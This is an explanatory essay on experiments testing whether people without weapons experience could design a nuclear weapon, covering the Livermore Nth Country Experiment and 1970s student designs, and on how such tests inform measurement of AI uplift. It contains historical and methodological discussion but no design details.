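# Testing whether people with modest training can design nuclear weapons, and what such tests say about AI uplift

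## The barriers to a nuclear weapon, and how a test can measure them

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the ability to make them, to states or groups that lacked them. It has been slow, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts only nine states that have the weapons. How much of this is because the knowledge is hard to get, and how much is because the materials are?

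Since 1964, governments and weapons laboratories have tried to answer parts of that question by experiment. They take people with no weapons experience and no access to classified material, give them a task from a weapons effort or a safer stand-in for one, and see how far they get. AI developers now use the same approach to find out whether an AI model helps such people get further. What a test proves depends on which barrier its subjects actually had to cross.

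### The stages of a weapons effort

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction a weapon needs), design a device, build it, gain some confidence that it will work, and deliver it.

Getting the material is the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon for almost everyone. Uranium ore is widely available, but making it usable in a weapon takes specialised plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 background paper for the US Congress, called obtaining the material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest programme run openly, making about one bomb a year, would cost some $200 million at the prices of the time. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as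 much and still fail or be discovered. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) also concludes that the main barrier for terrorists, who would have to steal the material or get it from someone else, is obtaining enough fissile material rather than expertise.

Design is a different kind of barrier because a nuclear device produces no nuclear yield unless several physical conditions hold together. A badly made chemical weapon, by contrast, is still somewhat lethal, because the harm depends roughly on how much agent the attacker disperses. Nuclear design also requires competence in several fields and someone to integrate the work. Simpler, less efficient designs are easier, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that every design posed significant technical challenges.

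Fabrication turns the drawings into parts. Much of the equipment has ordinary industrial uses, so owning it reveals little about its purpose. The harder part is precise work with hazardous materials, which few people have done. These later stages are also much harder for outsiders to detect than the production of fissile material. Enrichment and reprocessing need large sites or produce detectable emissions, whereas the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog give this as the reason international monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material.

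The builders then need evidence that their weapon will work. A full nuclear test would provide it, but other countries would probably detect the test. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a state could field a workable weapon without a full test by relying on other evidence. But the National Academies expect a device improvised from stolen material to be less reliable than a state's weapon, less predictable in its yield and more prone to accidental detonation.

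Delivery requires little accuracy because the explosion is so large. It is considerably harder for a state that wants a warhead able to survive years of storage and a missile flight.

Analysts call the step that most limits an effort its binding constraint, because help with any other step changes little. If fissile material is the binding constraint, a test in which subjects design a weapon assuming they already have plutonium leaves out the largest barrier. Such a test can still be worth running, because a state that already has the material, or a group that has stolen some, faces only the remaining stages.

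### Who is trying, and how skilled they are

A state can build plants, pay hundreds of specialists for a decade and keep inspectors off its territory, though doing so has political consequences. An organised group has money and several people but no realistic way to produce its own nuclear material. The National Academies say that state assistance of any kind would substantially raise such a group's odds of building a reliable device. A lone person has only their own skills and time, and the task calls for many kinds of expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment was writing about states and the National Academies about terrorists, so neither's conclusions apply directly to the other's subject, and still less to someone working alone.

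Skill varies separately from organisation, and three levels recur in the tests: no technical training, a basic technical degree, and a research doctorate. Someone with a basic technical degree can follow a textbook and do the calculations in it. Someone with a doctorate has also practised finding out things that no textbook contains, which is a large part of what a weapon designer without classified access has to do.

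Testers have used "moderately skilled" and similar terms for people with quite different levels of skill. The Nth Country Experiment, a weapons laboratory's test of 1964–1967, used physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. The man who ran it for the laboratory placed them in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes complete beginners. That definition may change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework.

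Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds, one for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and one for a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Both now cover only chemical and biological weapons, but an earlier version applied the lower threshold to nuclear weapons as well.

A headline that "non-experts" designed a bomb, or that AI helps "novices", means little unless the reader knows what training those people had. Someone with a doctorate in physics can be an expert at one stage and a beginner at the next, because the degree doesn't provide training in metallurgy or explosives.

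### What is public and what is secret

The physical principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades. Detailed design information remains secret, especially what the nuclear states learned from years of building and testing. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a determined state could reconstruct much of the secret information, given time and money. Much has also been published openly about improvised devices, but some of it is wrong, and a reader without training can't easily tell which parts.

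Under US law, a new nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody writes it down, whoever that is. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Nuclear weapons information belongs to a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a glossary entry taken from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines this as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (the Act's term, which includes fissile material); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only information the government has since declassified, with no exception for private authors or for work done entirely from library books.

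This is usually called "born classified". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, where it covered all atomic-energy information. Congress kept the project's strict controls in the first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists Restricted Data among the federal controls on privately generated science, along with secrecy orders on patents.

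Because of classification, the better the subjects do, the less anyone may publish about the test. The National Security Archive found that when the Energy Department released the Nth Country papers, the department's reviewers withheld even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. Outsiders therefore mostly have to take the judges' word for the result. Classification also hinders AI developers, who need someone who already knows the classified answers to check whether their models' answers about weapons are correct. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as an area for further research, and says that it would decide on stronger safeguards with the US government because of "the complexity of classified information handling".

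Secrecy laws can control only explicit knowledge, which is what somebody has put into words or drawings. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement gained through practice and contact with experienced people, and it is hard to convey in writing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues) compares it to what separates a great chef from someone who owns a good recipe book. How much a lack of tacit knowledge holds back a weapons effort is disputed, and most of the evidence comes from the record of state programmes.

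### Six features of a test

In some tests of the past sixty years, participants had to produce a design on paper. In others, they had to make a purchase, do a piece of laboratory work or answer questions. These tests can be compared on six features.

1. The subjects: who they were, how many, and who picked them. Nobody can recruit a sample of would-be attackers, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concedes that a truly representative group is probably out of reach. Volunteers from a good university may be more able than the people the test is about, and less driven.
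2. The information allowed. This might be a library, the open internet, an AI model, or some of what the subjects already knew from their jobs.
3. The help allowed, meaning money, equipment, computing and other people. A subject who can send a calculation to a specialist is in a different position from one who has to do it alone.
4. The outcome measured. Few testers can ask for the dangerous thing itself, so they use a proxy task, a safer one that stands in for it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks for separate studies to establish when success at the proxy predicts success at the real task. Without them, a high score on the proxy may reflect nothing more than skill at the proxy.
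5. The judge: who decided what counted as success, with what knowledge, and whether the judge knew which subjects had received help.
6. The comparison: what the testers set the result against.

The last one decides whether a test can measure uplift at all.

### Uplift, and why it needs a control group

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a harmful task caused by a given aid, measured against the same task without it. If *p*₀ is the success rate without the aid and *p*₁ the rate with it, there are two ways to put a number on the improvement:

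- as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀

In a hypothetical test, 5% of people succeed at a task unaided and 10% succeed with an AI model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but one can change while the other stays the same. A rise from 50% to 55% is also 5 points, but only a factor of 1.1. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a factor of 2, but only 0.1 points.

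For anyone worried about actual attacks, the difference in success rates usually matters more than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. If 200 people try, a rise from 5% to 10% means about ten more successes, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% means an average of 0.2 more, though both double the rate. Published results are often ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of past studies that lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Converting such a ratio into a difference requires the unaided score, and the ratio is undefined if no unaided subject succeeds.

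Without an unaided group, a test can't measure uplift. Suppose 10% of people with the AI model succeed. If 10% would have succeeded with a search engine, the uplift is zero. If 2% would have, the uplift is 8 percentage points, or a factor of 5. If 15% would have, the model made people worse at the task. Testing more people with the model would not distinguish these cases. Testing the same people first without the model and then with it is not much better, because they learn from the first attempt.

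An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with the aid being tested or without it, as a control group. Because assignment is random, any other differences between the groups are due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that readers check whether a claim of uplift states which people and task it covers, what access they had, how large the effect was, on what outcome, over what period and compared with what. It also warns that organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, has used it to mean how much a model improves on the previous one, a comparison that involves no human subjects.

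Most of the older tests had no control group, so although a single success could show that something was possible, they could not show how much any particular source of help had contributed. The same is true of red-teaming, in which experts probe a system as an adversary would.

Testers who use a control group must decide which tools its members may use. OpenAI sets its threshold for novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic sets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model will tend to show less uplift against a later baseline. Control subjects may also use AI they are not supposed to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that control subjects can consult a chatbot at home. In the invented example, if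 a fifth of the control group did so and gained the full benefit, the group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6% and the measured uplift would fall from 5 percentage points to 4.

Some trials therefore have a third arm, in which the model does the task alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends this arm because a person who merely copies the model's answer will look like a person the model has made more capable.

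Uplift is hardest to measure when successes are rare. With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 5% and 10%, the usual margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, so the trial could easily miss a real doubling. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 aided subjects as a starting point for detecting successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 100, there is only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 300 people.

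Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining fissile material and, if it does, a 40% chance of completing everything else. Its overall chance is 4 in 10,000. An aid that raises the 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance to 8 in 10,000, an increase of 0.04 percentage points. A trial of the later stages could estimate the 40% and the 80%, but not the 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material.

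## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964–1967

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb from the open literature. A third joined them the next year. The laboratory judged that they had succeeded, and writers still cite the result as proof that designing a bomb is easy. Outsiders must rely on a handful of reports from which government reviewers have deleted the most important passages.

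### The unnamed country

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts used the term "fourth country problem" for the question of who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In their first formal estimate, in June 1957, they judged that up to ten countries could make nuclear weapons on a limited scale (National Security Archive, 2005). France became the fourth country in February 1960. Since nobody could say how many more would follow, the analysts replaced "fourth" with "Nth". That autumn Paul Doty (1960), in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, listed twenty nations that could acquire nuclear weapons on their own and expected at least six more to join the list within a decade. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

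The CIA's secret estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) judged that eight countries besides France had the means to build a usable nuclear force within ten years, but that only China had started. It allowed one to two years from a decision to a first test for Canada, and five to six for Italy or Japan. It also judged that cost was becoming less of a barrier, partly because the spread of information made expensive mistakes less likely. That judgment assumed something about how far published information would take a newcomer, which is roughly what Livermore set out to test.

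Little is public about who at the laboratory proposed the test or why. W. J. (Jim) Frank, who ran it, was a physicist who had played a central part in developing the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. He gave his reasons in a briefing that he and two of the designers gave around Washington. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) includes an edited transcript. Frank said that after the war many people believed the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. Most technical people, he said, thought the understanding was much harder to pass on, a view that later writers have developed under the name of tacit knowledge. But he said nobody had looked very carefully at the minimum a country needed.

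Frank saw two large technical problems for a new nuclear state: making the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The experiment covered only the second, and it left out political obstacles such as the treaties against testing and proliferation.

### The task and the people

The designers got their instructions in a memorandum from A. J. Hudgins, whom the laboratory had made their only contact. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the memorandum. The aim was to find out whether a few well-trained people could, with modest effort and no classified information, design a "credible" nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant yield". The designers were to imagine working for a small nation that wanted a few such weapons to gain more influence in its foreign relations.

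The laboratory never told the designers how large a militarily significant yield was, and when someone at a briefing asked, they could only quote the memorandum. The lack of a numerical pass mark makes the laboratory's later verdict harder to interpret. The designers took "credible" strictly and felt that whatever they submitted had to work.

All three had finished their doctorates in 1964, though some later headlines wrongly called them students. David Dobson, from Berkeley, had written his thesis on a form of radioactivity but had never taken a course in nuclear physics. He had once seen an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. David Pipkorn had a first degree in electrical engineering from Princeton and a doctorate in solid-state physics from Illinois. Robert Selden, who joined in March 1965 as an Army officer on a research posting, had studied liquid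 helium at Wisconsin. He had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics, from a professor who had been at Los Alamos during the war, and had attended a three-hour Army presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons.

Selden knew he was weak in nuclear physics, so at his interview for the posting he tried hard to recall everything he could. The interviewer didn't seem to care how little he remembered. Selden found this strange until he got to Livermore and learned what the job was.

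Frank called the three typical of the physicists Livermore hired. Such recruits arrived with no training in the branches of physics that weapon designers use most, and they knew little about reactors.

### The rules

The designers could use any unclassified source but had to avoid classified information, because the experiment tested whether they could design a weapon from the open literature alone. If they had read or overheard a secret, their success would not have shown that the open literature was enough.

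The rule was awkward to follow because they worked among the people they were supposed to learn nothing from. Any design they produced would legally be Restricted Data, so they needed "Q" clearances (William Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*) and had to work inside the laboratory's fence.

Dobson and Selden wrote a long account of every possible leak they could remember. Selden once heard a colleague in the next office drawing on a blackboard and saying "detonation", so he decided to leave. When a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out too early, the designers inferred from her hurry that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. They locked up a colleague's classified document overnight, in its envelope, because his secretary had gone home. At a lecture for employees' families, the speaker said he would try to say nothing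 useful to any Nth country that might be listening.

The designers considered the leaks inside the laboratory minor. They pointed out that a casual remark became a clue only because they knew the speaker understood weapon design. Two encounters outside the laboratory did influence the work, though neither involved classified information. In one, Selden asked the physicist Richard Feynman about a popular history of the first bomb test. He came back from the other more confident in the team's grasp of part of the physics. Government reviewers have deleted the substance of several entries in this account, so an outsider can't check whether the designers picked up as little as they thought.

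The participants had to communicate in writing with the committee that oversaw the work. Frank wanted to avoid what he called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", because a beginner can tell from an expert's reaction that a guess is right. Writing also left a complete record of what each side had told the other.

Making requests slowed the work, though, because the designers spent a great deal of time wording them and working out what the answers meant. In the first year and a half, they were so aware of how little they knew that they postponed some requests and never made others, for fear of looking foolish to the senior weapons staff who answered them. Ordinary researchers also rely on having to explain and defend their ideas to equally able colleagues with different backgrounds, and Frank thought the designers had missed this.

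Laboratory staff would do calculations, experiments or literature searches, but only in reply to a specific request that stated the problem and the conditions for solving it. They were to use only information and techniques in the open literature, and they volunteered nothing. Frank compared them to the New Englander in an old joke who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the other way.

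The rule was meant to stop the experts from steering the design while still giving the designers the calculating power that a small state might have. It also required the designers to know what to ask. They later told audiences that coming up with the right questions seemed to be a major part of the problem. The Livermore rules deliberately preserved that difficulty, but an AI model that provides information its user forgot to ask for could remove some of it.

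The designers had to identify every source and write down as much of their progress as possible, which let the laboratory check that each idea came from public material. This rule produced a reading list, which the Energy Department still withholds.

Finally, the designers were to assume that anyone could make any material into any shape. This took fabrication and procurement out of the experiment, so that any failure would be due to the design. It also meant that a success could not show whether a small nation could have made the parts. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on interviews from 2003, the final report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to have built the device. The drawings may have been that detailed, but under this rule the designers did not have to check whether the parts could be made.

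### Three years instead of one

The laboratory planned a one-year experiment because Dobson and Pipkorn held one-year appointments, and the two agreed to work on it half-time. In December 1964 they decided to design a plutonium implosion weapon, the type dropped on Nagasaki, rather than a simpler uranium weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima. A fictional "Nth Country Treasury Department" had told them that their country could afford to make only one of the two materials. They gave economic and technical reasons for their choice, but also admitted that implosion appealed to them more because it was the harder problem. They later wrote that they could have submitted a uranium design much sooner.

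F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the result, wrote that a scientist would naturally choose the interesting problem, but the government of an Nth country might prefer quick results. They also doubted that any government would ask its weapon designers to settle a question about the national economy. Even these three people could therefore have designed a nuclear weapon in less time than the experiment took.

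Progress was uneven at first. The designers tended to work separately, duplicated some effort, and worked hardest when the committee was about to inspect their notebooks. Selden worked on the project full-time from March 1965. By December 1965 they had their first complete design.

Looking back, they divided what they had learned into three levels of understanding:

- At the first level they understood the basic ideas of how a nuclear explosive works and the main choices open to a designer. They noted that three scientists had already got this far in public, in a 1960 report on the Nth country problem for the National Planning Association.
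- At the second level they could put rough numbers to those ideas and specify a complete device. The design of December 1965 belongs here.
- At the third level they could calculate in a meaningful way how such a device would behave from start to finish. The final design came out of this work, during 1966.

They recognised these levels only when they wrote their report. In the autumn of 1965 they thought they could finish the necessary calculations and submit a final design in a month or two. They did not know that the calculations would take them to "a completely new level of understanding". They wrote that they would have submitted a second-level design instead if they had known how long it would take.

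The final design was as good as it was partly because of a mistake about the schedule. Without that mistake, the laboratory would have judged a much cruder design and might have reached a different verdict. The designers assessed their early design using what they learned later, but the passage with their assessment has been deleted.

Throughout 1966 the physicists worried about bringing the experiment to a close and, by their own account, "greatly" underestimated the time they still needed. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden told the briefing audiences. To finish sooner, they skipped at least one request to the laboratory, but then spent considerably longer satisfying themselves that their own estimates were good enough.

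The participants finished the first version of their final design in April 1966. They submitted a second version as final in September and a complete draft of the report in December, and made their last corrections in March 1967. Frank noted with some amusement that in February they had changed their predicted yield at the last minute, as professional designers traditionally do.

The experiment took three person-years of work over about two and a half years. By the designers' breakdown, roughly half of that work was done in the first year and a half and the rest in 1966. Estimates of how much of it was writing rather than design differ. In the summary report, the designers said that writing their final report took about half a person-year. In the later briefing, Frank said that the final report and other documentation took almost half of the total, or nearly one and a half person-years. His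 figure covers more kinds of paperwork, which may explain the difference. Subtracting these estimates leaves between about one and a half and two and a half person-years for design, though the designers cautioned that they could not simply subtract the writing time, because writing had helped them clarify their ideas.

Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that a test had taken place, and gave them the results. On 10 April the committee held a small party to celebrate "N = 6", with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". N was 6 because China had become the fifth nuclear power in October 1964, five months into the experiment.

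### How good was the design?

Dobson and Selden then took turns presenting their work to the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the State Department, the weapons laboratories and others. Frank told these audiences that two facts were unclassified: Livermore had done the experiment using only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost every other detail was secret.

Robert Fulton, who attended the briefing, summarized it for State Department colleagues in a December 1967 memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*. He wrote that three young physicists working part-time had achieved a "workable" weapon design in about three years, and that this had fairly serious implications for arms control. He also noted that the laboratory had let them have calculations made on its computers. The memorandum shows that the briefing persuaded officials, but Fulton was relaying the laboratory's account,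 so it is not an independent assessment of the design.

The only public statement about the size of the explosion the device would have produced comes from Dobson. He told a journalist decades later that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank took the two of them aside and said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive's account, which draws on the interviews, this was when they first learned whether their design could work.

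This story has two problems. First, reports from the time contradict its timing. The laboratory gave the designers the test results in April 1967, more than a year before the last briefings, and the briefing itself had a section about what came after the test. Perhaps Frank's remark was just the first time anyone had told them the result in plain words. Second, Frank ran the experiment and edited the summary report, so his remark doesn't independently confirm the official verdict.

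"Same order of magnitude" is also a loose phrase. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so if the phrase means within a factor of ten, it covers yields from 1.5 to 150 kilotons.

The surviving parts of Eby and Germain's critique, the only technical review in the released papers, are less enthusiastic. They ran the design through the laboratory's computer codes, which the designers had never had, and got results that differed from two of the designers' numbers. They also wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". The designers, by contrast, believed that their final design was credible without a test, though they saw no way to achieve this for a hydrogen bomb.

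The reviewers' scepticism fits the view of CIA analysts, who wrote in 1963 that an untested weapon of original design might be unreliable, and that a country would stockpile one only under the most unusual and pressing circumstances.

The laboratory's "successful" and the reviewers' "unwarranted" could both be right if they refer to different things, though this is only a guess. A device can explode with a militarily significant yield and still miss its designers' prediction by a wide margin. The surviving sentences of the critique are about how well the designers could predict the yield, and the released text doesn't show whether the laboratory's figure was higher or lower than the designers'.

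In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the device to work as planned. "We have no evidence that it was a success," he wrote, and he called it unwarranted, if not misleading, to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. His hunch was that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He thought three more experienced physicists with some engineering and chemistry between them might have done better.

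He wrote this before the government released the briefing transcript in which Frank calls the experiment successful. The transcript weakens the claim that there is no evidence of success, though a single unexplained word from the organisers is weak evidence. The point about confidence still holds, because the weapon states trust their designs on the basis of thousands of test explosions, and the Livermore designers had no tests to rely on.

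Dan Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), by contrast, claims in its summary line that three postdocs with "no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb. The biographical notes in the reports don't support "no nuclear knowledge", and the released papers are not enough to establish that the design would have worked. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) concludes that whether the design met its goal remains undetermined, which is a reasonable conclusion for anyone without a security clearance.

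The argument has lasted so long because of the deletions. In the preface to the summary report, Frank summarized the findings in two statements and drew a third from the cost estimates, but reviewers removed all three. The Energy Department released part of the report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive, but the report attracted wide notice only in 2003, when Stober and a *Guardian* journalist interviewed the designers. The briefing transcript came out in January 2025. It lists at least 97 questions, including what the laboratory would have done if the experiment had failed and what the designers would now tell their spies to steal, but most of the answers are blank. The National Security Archive has appealed, arguing that some of the deleted material may already be public in the summary report.

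Wellerstein told the technology site Gizmodo, for *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, that he was less interested in the final design than in the route to it. He wanted to know whether people working from open sources follow the same reasoning as the Los Alamos designers or reach a weapon some other way, but the deletions hide that as well.

### Three person-years against a plutonium plant

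C. R. Henry's appendix to the summary report estimates the cost of making the weapon, and gives the best idea of how large the design problem was compared with the rest of the work. For a country that wanted five to ten weapons a year, Henry gave a typical estimate of $60 million to build the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium, and about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. Turning the plutonium into weapons would take a separate complex of about ten buildings and some 400 people. He expected plutonium production to be the slowest step and the major expense.

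If "several hundred" means 300, running the plutonium plant for one year takes 300 person-years of labour, a hundred times what the whole design project used. Adding the 400 people at the weapon complex brings the total to 700 person-years, more than 230 times the design effort. Neither figure includes construction labour.

The gap in money is just as wide. If each person-year of design cost $50,000 including overheads, an invented figure that is probably generous for the 1960s, the design would have cost $150,000, or 0.25% of the price of the plutonium plant.

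Henry's estimate may be low. In 1963, CIA analysts estimated that a programme producing one or two weapons a year would cost $140–180 million up to the first detonation and $20–30 million a year after that. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the CIA's covered a whole programme and Henry's covered only plutonium production, but his plant was meant to supply several times as many weapons. If the plutonium cost more than he estimated, the cost of the design would be even smaller by comparison.

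This is good evidence that design would have been a small part of an Nth country's budget, but weaker evidence that design would have been easy, because a country might have nobody capable of the work even if it needs only a few people. The comparison also mixes a measurement, the three person-years the designers spent, with an estimate, the cost of the plants, which Henry based on published reactor costs. He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build.

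### What one team can prove

If the laboratory's verdict was right, the experiment showed that at least one team of physicists without weapons experience could use the open literature of the mid-1960s to produce a design that professionals accepted. That would disprove the claim that secrecy made design impossible for outsiders.

The experiment can't show how often such a team would succeed. If only one in twenty similar teams could have done it, a team picked at random would still have had a 5% chance of success. One success in one attempt therefore doesn't rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual standard of statistical evidence.

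When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank in effect said no, and he put these three in the top quartile. Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and stricter still in choosing postdocs, who it wanted to have already shown they could do independent research. A rich country could find many such people in the 1960s, but a poor one with a handful of physicists might have struggled to. The experiment doesn't show how a less able team would have done.

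The lack of a comparison group also limits the result. To measure how much secrecy slows designers down, which is what the experiment is usually taken to test, the laboratory would have needed a second team with access to the secrets. To measure the value of the computing and the expert staff, it would have needed a team without them. The closest comparison is wartime Los Alamos, but the designers said they were in no position to make a valid one. Los Alamos had far more people, including some of the best physicists in the world, and a war to motivate them. The Livermore team had two decades of published physics and knew from the start that a bomb could be built, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, had testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off".

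Working inside a weapons laboratory biased the test in both directions. The designers had good computers and an excellent library, and they could trust the answers to well-posed questions, whereas a small state's support staff might have sent back wrong results without knowing it. Some hints probably got through as well. But the designers worked part-time, could not discuss their ideas with anyone outside the team, and had to submit a finished design without learning anything from building it. Dobson and Selden thought this last condition made their task harder in one sense than preparing a real device for a real test. The released papers don't show which set of effects was larger.

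The laboratory that designed and supervised the experiment also judged it. No outsider could have judged it better, since hardly anyone else had the codes or the experience, but the result is still one institution's opinion of its own project. No second laboratory has published an assessment.

Popular accounts have rarely kept to these limits. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) says the experiment demonstrated that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. It also says Pentagon officials launched the project, but the laboratory belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The designers themselves hoped their work would help in judging how hard it was for an Nth country to develop nuclear explosives, but wrote that making that judgement was "clearly outside the scope of our part of the Experiment".

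After 2001 the worry shifted from small states to terrorists, and people began to cite the experiment as evidence of that threat too. Selden, who had gone on to design weapons and become chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. His professional opinion may well be right, but the experiment did not establish it. Livermore had asked for a weapon that would give a small nation more influence abroad, and the designers chose their material and method with a state's long-term programme in mind. Wellerstein points out that a terrorist group could do terrible damage with a much smaller explosion and would have little reason to attempt such a complicated design.

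## Student bomb designs and the Progressive case in the 1970s

The Livermore designers had doctorates, a weapons laboratory's computers and reviewers who knew the secret answers. In the 1970s two students and a journalist, with far less help, set out to show that secrecy no longer protected anyone. Newspapers covered their work heavily, but it is weaker evidence than the Livermore work about how hard a nuclear weapon is to design.

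### Two students

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapon designer, inspired both student projects. He argued in John McPhee's book *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974) that terrorists who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon, and he wanted governments to guard the material better.

The American television series Nova took up his question in 1975 and had a 20-year-old student design a bomb from unclassified information. The archive entry for the programme, GBH's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), states that it is easy to build an atom bomb from "non-classified materials" before it gives the question to be investigated, which was how easy it would be to design one. "Materials" there probably means documents. But a University of Utah catalogue entry for the same film, Angier's *Plutonium Connection* (1975), says the student "developed an atomic bomb" from readily available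 materials, which wrongly implies that plutonium was easy to get. The programme's makers also had a reason to want a finished design, since an abandoned attempt would have made poor television.

John Aristotle Phillips, a 20-year-old Princeton undergraduate, started his project on his own initiative. He was the son of a Yale engineering professor and had some training in physics and engineering. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, Phillips needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Phillips had read McPhee's book for the seminar and wanted to prove Taylor right. He called himself a below-average student and reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could".

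Dyson agreed to advise Phillips but said he would give him no classified information. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports, did his own calculations, and telephoned companies without telling them his real purpose. Because of these calls, his project did not test the open literature alone, as Livermore had tried to do. He spent "several months" on the project, according to IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated A Student's Paper For Designing A Nuclear Bomb*, and handed in his paper in May 1976. Lange says that Phillips had to guess at one part of the design but found everything else important.

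Dyson, who had supervised the work, gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. In his memoir, *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he wrote that he was impressed by how quickly and competently Phillips had learned the physics, and that the ease with which Phillips had collected the information gave him "the shivers". But he never said that the bomb would have worked. He thought the sketch of it was "far too sketchy" for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode.

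Frank Chilton, a nuclear physicist in California, was more generous. He thought Phillips had overcome some of the major pitfalls in building a nuclear device, according to a press report reproduced on the website Knowol. That is still well short of designing a working weapon, because a device that avoids most of the pitfalls can still produce no nuclear yield.

### Why an expert's praise doesn't validate a design

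An expert who reads a student's paper can check that the student has understood the principles and made no gross errors. To find out whether the device would explode, somebody has to calculate its behaviour with methods checked against real explosions, or build and test it. The Livermore reviewers had such methods, and they found the designers' confidence in their yield unwarranted. Nobody is known to have analysed Phillips's design this way, and his paper's A was a grade by undergraduate standards.

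Secrecy makes an expert's opinion of a bomb design harder to interpret. A physicist who knows classified information can't publish a list of the design's mistakes, because the corrections would be secret. If the physicist praises the design in general terms without mentioning faults, an outsider can't tell whether it has none or the physicist isn't allowed to discuss them.

Reports of student bomb designs are also subject to selection bias, because newspapers cover the students who succeed and never hear of those who fail. If 50 students try to design a bomb and each has a 5% chance of producing something that impresses a professor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Readers who hear only about the success may conclude that most students could do it. Nobody knows how many students tried in the 1970s, so we can infer almost nothing about the success rate from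 Phillips's success.

The people involved wanted publicity, too. Lange writes that Dyson and Phillips went to the press because showing that no secrets were left would have no effect unless people heard about it. In another version, a fellow student tipped off a local reporter, and Taylor then advised Phillips that going public might help stop France from selling nuclear technology to Pakistan. Either way, the story reached the public as an argument for tighter safeguards.

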